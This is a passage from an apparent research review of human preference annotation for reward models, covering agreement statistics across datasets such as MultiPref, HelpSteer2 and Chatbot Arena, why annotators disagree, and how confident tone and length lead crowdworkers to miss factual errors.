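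Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. Ties make up 26% of the labels in the length-filtered version that *ResponseRank* (2025) used. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on labels from before its developers filtered out the most contested ones. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref and found that the two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of pairs.

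Jha also compared experts with crowdworkers. With only two people in each group, the "majority" often depended on how ties were broken, and the share of pairs on which the groups named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% across tie-breaking rules. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. These pairs are probably easier than average, but the groups still named opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

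High raw agreement can also mean little if one model nearly always wins. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two experts compared GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo and agreed 79.4% of the time. One expert chose GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% of cases and the other in 89.4%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed 76% of the time, so kappa is only 0.16. Recording the same verdicts as "left" or "right", with the order shuffled, would make chance agreement 50% and kappa 0.59. Both values are valid, but the lower one measures whether the experts agreed on the cases where GPT-4-Turbo did not win.

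Agreement depends on which pairs are compared as well as on who the annotators are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85%. The figures below are therefore a poor guide to which dataset had the best annotators.

| Labels | Source | People compared | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
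| OpenAI summaries | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with one another | Left out | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | Training annotators with one another | Not specified | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced no training data | Not specified | 77% |
| Helpful and Harmless | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | Left out, with the weakest preferences | About 63% |
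| Helpful and Harmless, audit | Chehbouni and colleagues | Auditors sorting chosen answers into three classes | Not applicable | κ = 0.50 |
| Helpful and Harmless, relabelled | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students with one another | Included | 59%; weighted κ = 0.40 |
| MT-Bench | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Mostly graduate students | Included / left out | 63% / 81% |
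| Chatbot Arena | *Chatbot Arena* | Visitors with experts | Not specified | 73–83% |
| Chatbot Arena | *Chatbot Arena* | Experts with one another | Not specified | 79–90% |
| VisionArena | *VisionArena* | Experts with one another | Included / left out | 59% / 77% |
| MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | Experts and crowdworkers together | Included | Weighted κ = 0.27 |
| MultiPref | Jha | Two experts | Included | 50% |
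| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Zhang and colleagues | Three to five annotators per pair | Included | Weighted κ = 0.39 |
| Research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with one another | Not offered | 71%; Fleiss's κ = 0.43 |
| 120 pairs of chatbot answers | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Five annotators | Included / left out | α = 0.47 / mean κ = 0.68 |

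Model rankings are much more stable than individual labels because many disagreements cancel out. In VisionArena, model scores based on visitors' votes had a correlation of 0.88 with those based on experts' votes. Jha found that MultiPref's expert and crowd labels put its six models in the same order, although the same amount of disagreement would reorder a typical ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. Reward models train on individual labels, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence about the quality of their training data.

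### What agreement implies about a reward model's accuracy

Developers test a reward model by counting how often it picks the answer that annotators chose. The maximum possible score on this test is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound.

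Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = q² + (1 − q)²  and  q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 73% of the time (a = 0.73), each picks the right answer 84% of the time (q = 0.84). A reward model that always picked the right answer would match one annotator's label 84% of the time and the majority vote of three annotators 93% of the time. Two annotators agree with each other less often than this model matches one of them because either annotator can make a mistake.

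On these assumptions, 71.4% agreement on the research reports implies an accuracy ceiling of 83% against one expert's labels and 92% against the majority label of three experts. The team used majority labels, and the best model-written rubrics matched 65.7% of them. That is 26 points below the ceiling, although only 6 points below the agreement rate. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward models predicted the preferences of the annotators who labelled their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. The 72.4% accuracy almost equals the rate at which humans agreed, but the reward models may still have had more than ten points to gain.

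MT-Bench offers direct evidence that the raw agreement rate between people doesn't limit how often a model can agree with them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers counted its verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, which excluded some of the closest pairs.

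The calculation changes if people have different tastes. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. They again agree 73% of the time, but no reward model can match a single annotator more than 73% of the time, because half the labels on the split pairs will differ from its prediction.

For any pair of answers, let d be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular answer minus the share who prefer the other. Two annotators agree with probability (1 + d²) / 2, and the best possible reward model matches a single annotator with probability (1 + d) / 2. Raw agreement of 73% means that the average of d² is 0.46. The average of d must then lie between 0.46 and 0.68 (√0.46), so the ceiling on a reward model's average accuracy is between 73% and 84%. Raw agreement is therefore the lowest value the ceiling can take, provided that the annotators come from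 one pool and choose independently.

Repeated labels help show where a dataset lies in that range. In OpenAI's summarisation data, individual annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time. If the disagreements were independent errors and researchers were as accurate as annotators, the majority vote of three annotators should agree with researchers about 78% of the time. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the majority should agree with researchers no more often than a single annotator does. The majority actually agreed 77% of the time, which is close to the prediction for independent errors, although the measured rates have margins of error of a few points.

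Annotators may also differ in skill. If one annotator is always right and another is right 73% of the time, they agree on 73% of pairs, but the formula incorrectly gives an accuracy of 84% for both.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. The equation for a has a second solution, q = 0.16, because annotators who are wrong 84% of the time agree exactly as often as annotators who are right 84% of the time. Accuracy that low is implausible across a whole dataset, but it is plausible for well-written but false responses.

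Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four fifths of pairs and only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the false answer is better written. They agree on 82% of pairs in both groups, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, but their actual accuracy is 74%. A reward model that always picked the true answer would match 74% of the labels, while one that copied the annotators' usual mistakes would match 90%. A developer who chose the model with the higher test accuracy would therefore choose the one that prefers false answers when they are better written.

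### Pairwise choices compared with ratings

Developers often prefer pairwise choices to ratings because they expect people to agree more when they only have to say which answer is better. To test this, Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset and had 33 graduate students judge them in both formats, at different times and in a different order. Two students judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices by picking the answer with the higher rating.

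Exact agreement was slightly higher for choices than for ratings (59% against 54%), but weighted kappa was almost the same (0.40 against 0.38). When choosing, students also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Weighted kappa for these graded choices was 0.43, close to the 0.48 for the original ratings of single answers, though the two figures come from different scales. Students contradicted each other less often with ratings. They agreed, or at least one had no preference, in 86% of cases, compared with 81% for choices.

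The format changed which labels people gave more than it changed how often they agreed. A student's choice matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Of the pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format, only about a quarter also did so in the other. An item that looks ambiguous may therefore be ambiguous only in the format the developer used.

Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for direct choices over ratings. Fifteen specialists, five for each category of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on composition, brush technique and three other qualities. On the same pairs, all five specialists agreed 42.4% of the time when they chose directly and 28.7% when their choices were derived from ratings. Fleiss's kappa was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for derived ones.

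Some of that gap may come from converting the ratings into comparisons. If a specialist rated two paintings 4, that counts as a tie, even if they would have picked one when asked to compare them. The specialists also did all the ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they made their choices. The choices took about 108 hours of expert time, against 7 for the ratings, mainly because each specialist compared 612 pairs but rated only 50 paintings.

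Asking for choices raised kappa by 0.02 in one study and 0.07 in the other. Neither study measured whether either format made people better at noticing factual errors.

### High agreement on wrong labels

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two annotators who approve every answer without checking it will agree perfectly, however many errors the answers contain, and so will two who always choose the longer answer. Showing annotators another judgment can also raise agreement. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment, and they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Such changes bring labels closer together whether or not GPT-4 was right.

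Anthropic's team told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, though the team said these were probably among the easiest lies to expose. If most annotators skip the same check, they will agree on the same false answers.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, as a more careful standard to compare crowdworkers against. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger when the writing was assertive. Nobody could have inferred this from the AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors in the first experiment, which the researchers considered good.

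For *Chatbot Arena*, experts spent three to five minutes on each pair of responses and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the site's visitors 5 to 10 percentage points less often than with each other. The paper attributes most of this gap to visitors making mistakes and missing factual errors. Measuring agreement only among visitors could not have revealed the gap.

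## Why annotators disagree

An agreement rate doesn't show why two annotators chose different answers. One may have missed a factual error, they may have wanted different things from an answer, or neither may have had a strong preference. Researchers who read a sample of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 attributed the disagreement to differences in length about twice as often as to errors in the answers. Another team found that people gave very different scores to the same answer on different occasions.

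### Ten causes of contested pairs

Both datasets originally included only combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual ones. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair recorded whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverged.

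The researchers then studied 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What divided annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
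| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Falsehoods and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause. For a MultiPref question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. For a HelpSteer2 instruction to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server in the first person, while the other printed only a command prompt.

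Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. So even with an agreed list of causes, the researchers differed a fair amount over why annotators had disagreed. The samples are also small, so a figure of 20% could easily be off by eight points or more.

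Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, since factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of them. This is persuasive for disagreements about style but less so for those about accuracy, because the team inferred annotators' reasons without collecting any new data from them. They could see when two responses differed in length, but not whether an annotator had overlooked a wrong date.

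The "errors" category also combines cases where some annotators missed an error with cases where they noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered. It includes only errors that divided annotators. If all four had missed the wrong year in the Great Fire answer, the pair would have counted as agreement and never entered the sample. The 14% and 24% are therefore not estimates of how often annotators prefer false answers.

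### Reward models on contested pairs

If annotators split evenly over a pair, a Bradley–Terry reward model should give the two answers nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two reward models on each dataset, one on majority labels and one on every individual label. Both started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave to the answer it scored higher, on pairs held out of training.

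| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about pairs with diverging preferences as about pairs where annotators agreed, and on HelpSteer2 they were only slightly less confident. Training on every label lowered confidence on both groups but did little to separate them. The models had probably learned that visible differences such as length and formatting decide preferences, but not that people disagree about which side of those differences is better. The Bradley–Terry formula does not itself force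 the models to be similarly confident about both groups.

Training the policy would magnify the problem. With β = 0.1, a probability of 0.80 turns into odds of about a million to one, even if annotators were evenly split.

The team's alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' models did. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has a spread. The model counts a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. This gives a predicted share of annotators for each label, and training fits those shares to the real ones. A pair looks contested when the two mean scores are close and the spreads are wide.

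HelpSteer2 also trained a model to predict how many annotators would choose each rating from 1 to 5 for an answer. The model flags answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. The best ordinary reward models they trained scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best distributional models scored 0.62 and 0.65. The mean-and-spread model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did, while the ratings model was about two percentage points less accurate. Even a model that scores 0.65 gets more than a third of these comparisons wrong, so a developer who used it to discard contested pairs would also discard many agreed ones.

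AI judges also picked winners when annotators disagreed. One did so in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as in the pairs where annotators agreed (73%). The researchers also used their ratings model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the model that complied. When a model responded to a vague prompt by asking what the user meant, it lost in five cases out of six. A developer who trained a model to ask would therefore lose points on WildBench, even though asking is a reasonable policy.

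### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator who prefers the longer answer today might prefer the shorter one next week. Most preference datasets can't show this because people rarely judge the same item twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in two datasets with scores out of 100. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers in conversation. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was.

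Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompts matched but the answers differed, so different scores may have been reasonable. In a robustness check in the same paper, 55% of PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, but the pool was much larger, at 43,933 pairs. The PluriHarms total covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores on four of them.

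The 15-point threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the annotators' own score changes. A stricter rule, which required a difference of two standard deviations for the individual annotator, reduced the rate of inconsistency in a wider pool of similar prompts from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

Better evidence comes from 44 exact repeats in PRISM, where one person scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points and the largest was 90. The researchers classified them by hand:

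- They called 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
- They called 14 (32%) constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
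- They attributed 4 (9%) to measurement artefacts, such as inattention. A chatbot had merely repeated the user's question, and one annotator gave that reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
- They judged 1 case (2%) to be a genuine but unsettled preference, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

The sample contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't show how often people score an identical answer consistently. The researchers also used their own judgment to classify the cases, considering the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. Their finding that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of the method.

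Their interpretation is least certain for factual answers, where it is hard to tell having no preference from making a mistake. They classified seven of the eight factual cases as non-attitudes, including a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching to which one person gave scores of 89 and 15. An annotator who misread the answer once, or doubted a rule and didn't check it, could have given the same two scores.

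Ghafouri and colleagues also tested sensitivity to wording in PluriHarms. They used three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request, and 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two prompts in a pair, and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. With only three pairs, the percentages may not hold for other content.

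### Do inconsistent annotators change the majority?

The paper's headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but its appendix gives a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

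The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The team's measure of consistency has another problem. It compares the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included requests at many levels of harm, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme can look inconsistent. The result does show that verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but the excluded half may have been no less reliable.

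Ghafouri and colleagues say they haven't tested whether filtering or down-weighting these annotators improves a reward model. The inconsistent scores would do more damage if they leaned in one direction, as the team believes they do on harm, than if they were random.

### Three readings of disagreement

In many contested pairs, annotators disagree about length or format, and there may be no correct label. Developers who treat disagreement as error assume that every pair has a correct label and that a careful annotator would find it, so their remedy is to combine labels or find better annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the strongest form of this view, in which better statistical models can correct for mistakes by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. The view has some support from OpenAI's summarisation data, where disagreements looked much like independent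 errors.

Others regard the differences as legitimate and want models to represent them. Li and colleagues argue that developers average away "a crucial signal of diverse, legitimate viewpoints". In their data, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to rate them as less harmful. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, whereas features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues argue that most of the variation lies between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain.

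They also found that AI models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual annotators. This suggests that something about each person is stable, but it needn't be their values. A personalised model can also learn someone's tendency to use the top of the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues think both camps assume too much, because there may be no stable preference to recover or represent. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 report that people asked the same political question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Later experiments found that people may choose one option but rate the other higher, and that they make different decisions when told "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". Preference labels show similar inconsistency. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often made choices that didn't match their own ratings.

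Annotators sometimes disagree because the two answers in a pair say nearly the same thing. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) identifies such paraphrases as one of two main sources of subjective disagreement; the other is prompts with several correct answers. A reward model may learn nothing useful from a choice between paraphrases.

Li's team and Ghafouri's team drew different conclusions from the same PluriHarms ratings. Both could be partly right, since a person can have a settled view about privacy and none about reactor chemistry. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a changeable preference can still be informative. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. They object to treating an indifferent answer or a reaction to wording the same way.

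They also describe disagreement that looks like a difference in values but comes from an unclear question. When asked which answer is more helpful, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the problem. The result is mixed-criteria labels, and the remedy is a clearer question rather than a personalised reward model.

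### Extensions, evidence and authorities

The right way to treat disagreement also depends on what the developer wants annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. As extensions of the designers, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. As evidence, they help establish either a fact or what a community thinks. As authorities, they represent the public and so have the right to decide how the system should behave.

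The roles call for different treatment of the same result. Suppose that five annotators split three to two:

| Role | Coyne's example | Whom to recruit | Is the split a warning sign? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | An excited or a neutral tone | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Use one label, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a medication dose is correct | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Usually use the majority's answer |
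| Evidence about a community | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable | A representative sample | No | Record 60%, because the split is the finding |
| Authority | Whether to take a position on a political controversy | A random, representative sample | No | Use majority rule by default, if it is fair to minorities |

InstructGPT's developers used annotators mainly to extend their own judgment. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if the aim is to copy the developers' judgment, but it would be self-defeating in a study of what the public finds offensive, because it would remove the people whose views differed from the developers'.

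Coyne classes Anthropic's crowdworkers as sources of evidence, because the company let them choose the criteria and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions lower agreement. An annotator told to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. This is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to test it.

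Coyne's recommendation needs a qualification for factual accuracy, because majority voting backfires on errors that most people miss. Designers who look up a fact, such as the year of the Great Fire, should overrule annotators who don't, because a record of the date is better evidence than five guesses. This is an exception to Coyne's claim that designers have no advantage over annotators on factual questions.

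A single answer can raise questions that belong to different roles. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would have a representative group decide whether a chatbot should answer the question. Similarly, the year of the Great Fire is a fact, but no fact determines how heavily to weigh a wrong year against good prose. A developer can set that weight as policy or ask a representative group to set it. When annotators give only an overall preference, each sets the weight privately.

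### Telling the readings apart

A split vote doesn't show which reading applies, but asking the same people again can help. For one pair, let a be the chance that two different annotators agree, and R the chance that one annotator gives the same answer twice. If annotators don't remember their first answer, then

stable share = (R − a) / (1 − a)

is the fraction of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose that annotators split evenly over the Great Fire pair, so that a = 0.5. If they repeat their own choices 90% of the time, the stable share is 0.8, and most of the split comes from people who consistently favour different answers. If they repeat them 55% of the time, it is only 0.1, and nearly all of the split comes from people changing their minds.

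Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings of a pair, preferably in separate sessions. One pair provides too few repeats for a precise estimate, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs, such as all those that differ mainly in length.

A low stable share suggests that annotators are guessing or have no settled preference. On a factual question, the developer can ask them to look up the answer and choose again. If their choices become consistent, they lacked knowledge, and the pair needs fact-checking. If they keep switching between two equally accurate answers, there is probably no stable preference to learn, and the developer can drop the pair or record a tie. The developer can also reword the question or swap the order of the answers to check whether something irrelevant is affecting the choice.

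A high stable share doesn't rule out error, since someone who firmly believes that the fire happened in 1665 will choose B every time. To test for this, the developer can show annotators a reliable source for 1666. Those who switch to A had made a mistake, and the developer should correct the label. The developer can ask those who still prefer B which answer is more accurate. If they say A, they know about the error and consider it less important than the extra detail. They disagree with the others about how to weigh accuracy against style, and more fact-checking won't resolve that.

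Some people will change their answer just because someone has challenged them, as may have happened when MT-Bench's annotators saw GPT-4's judgments. A careful test would therefore give some annotators a note of similar length and confidence that is irrelevant to the date. Only the extra changes among those who saw the real source would be evidence of error.

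## How style changes annotators' judgments of truth

Crowdworkers flag fewer factual errors in confident answers than in hesitant ones, even when the confident answers contain more of them. They also rate long answers with serious mistakes above short, accurate ones. Annotators may be skipping checks that take effort, treating a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, or letting a first impression influence their other judgments. Each explanation has some experimental support. Specialists catch more errors than crowdworkers but still miss many unless they have the evidence in front of them.

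### How much an error lowers a score

Hosking and colleagues tested how much different types of error lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models and the rest from human writers. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 using their own standards. A separate group checked the same texts for ten types of error.

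The researchers then used the second group's flags to predict the first group's scores with Lasso regression, which sets very small weights to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how much an error type lowers the score. Six of the ten error types had some effect. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. The other four types appeared in under 1% of texts, too rarely to measure their effects.

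The low weight for factual errors could mean that the scorers missed the errors rather than forgave them. The crowdworkers who flagged errors may also have missed some.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, factual accuracy and quality of English, and then edited the answers by hand where needed. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

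In 5,280 comparisons, 377 crowdworkers chose the answer they thought was better or called a tie. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty "experts", who had master's degrees but no special knowledge of the topics, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table shows the Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

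| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Long, correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Long, correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers rated the long correct answer only 66 points above the long answer with major errors, equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons. Experts rated it 270 points above, or 83%. Crowdworkers also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct answer, and slightly above the correct answer with bad grammar. Experts ranked both pairs the other way. Agreement between the two groups was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

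Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, so the wrong year in the Great Fire answer would count as one. Even the experts rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct answer. But each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. Preferring the longer answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since it usually contains more information. As a judge, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in the long answer and still preferred it to the short correct one.

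### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects judgments of accuracy by giving five models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to sound authoritative and persuasive, and two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 answers for errors. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

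| Style requested | Crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers flagged errors most often in hesitant answers and least often in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in hesitant ones. Even if every flag was correct, crowdworkers caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers in the models' normal style and less than a tenth in the assertive style. The earlier model of missed errors, in which 30% of annotators notice an error however polished the answer is, may therefore be too optimistic. Complex language had little effect on how often crowdworkers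 flagged errors.

Annotators seem to have used tone as evidence of accuracy, because they flagged more errors in the hesitant answers even though those answers contained fewer. If they had just been too lazy to check, they should have flagged fewer errors in every style. The researchers didn't record annotators' searches, so the experiment can't show whether a confident tone made them check less or made them trust the answer despite checking.

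Combining the annotators' labels may account for some of the missed errors. In the first experiment, the team took the most common verdict of four annotators and averaged ties. The second experiment used a similar method. If four annotators each independently caught 30% of errors, the combined rate would be only about 22%.

The researchers themselves checked only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their error rates could be off by about ten points. They also knew the hypothesis and could easily recognise an assertive answer, which may have biased their labels. The instructions changed content as well as tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and one hesitant model, asked how to make sloe gin, explained how to make ordinary gin. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

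A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity 0.53. An assertive tone may have raised the quality scores, or good answers may have seemed more assertive. The hidden instructions provide slightly better evidence that tone affects scores. Answers written to sound assertive scored a little higher than normal ones, and hesitant answers scored lowest. However, the hesitant instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may explain part of the drop.

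Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that could search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry analysis, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

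Researchers seem less easily swayed by style. On *SciArena* (2025), a site where they compare answers to scientific questions, they preferred answers with relevant and correctly attributed citations. They also had a weaker preference for longer answers than Search Arena users did, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, controlling for length, content and the models that wrote the answers. It also examined 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset with 31 PhD annotators. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over its rival on each feature grew by one standard deviation.

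| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Greater variety of cited sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

These are correlations, and Search Arena and SciArena differ in their questions and answers as well as their users. Annotators can also see that a numbered citation is missing from the reference list without opening any source. Penalising such mismatches therefore doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

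### First impressions

As an attention check in their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with the same model's answer to a different request. Annotators rated the swapped answer below the other one more than 97% of the time. The check also turned out to test how well annotators could separate one criterion from another.

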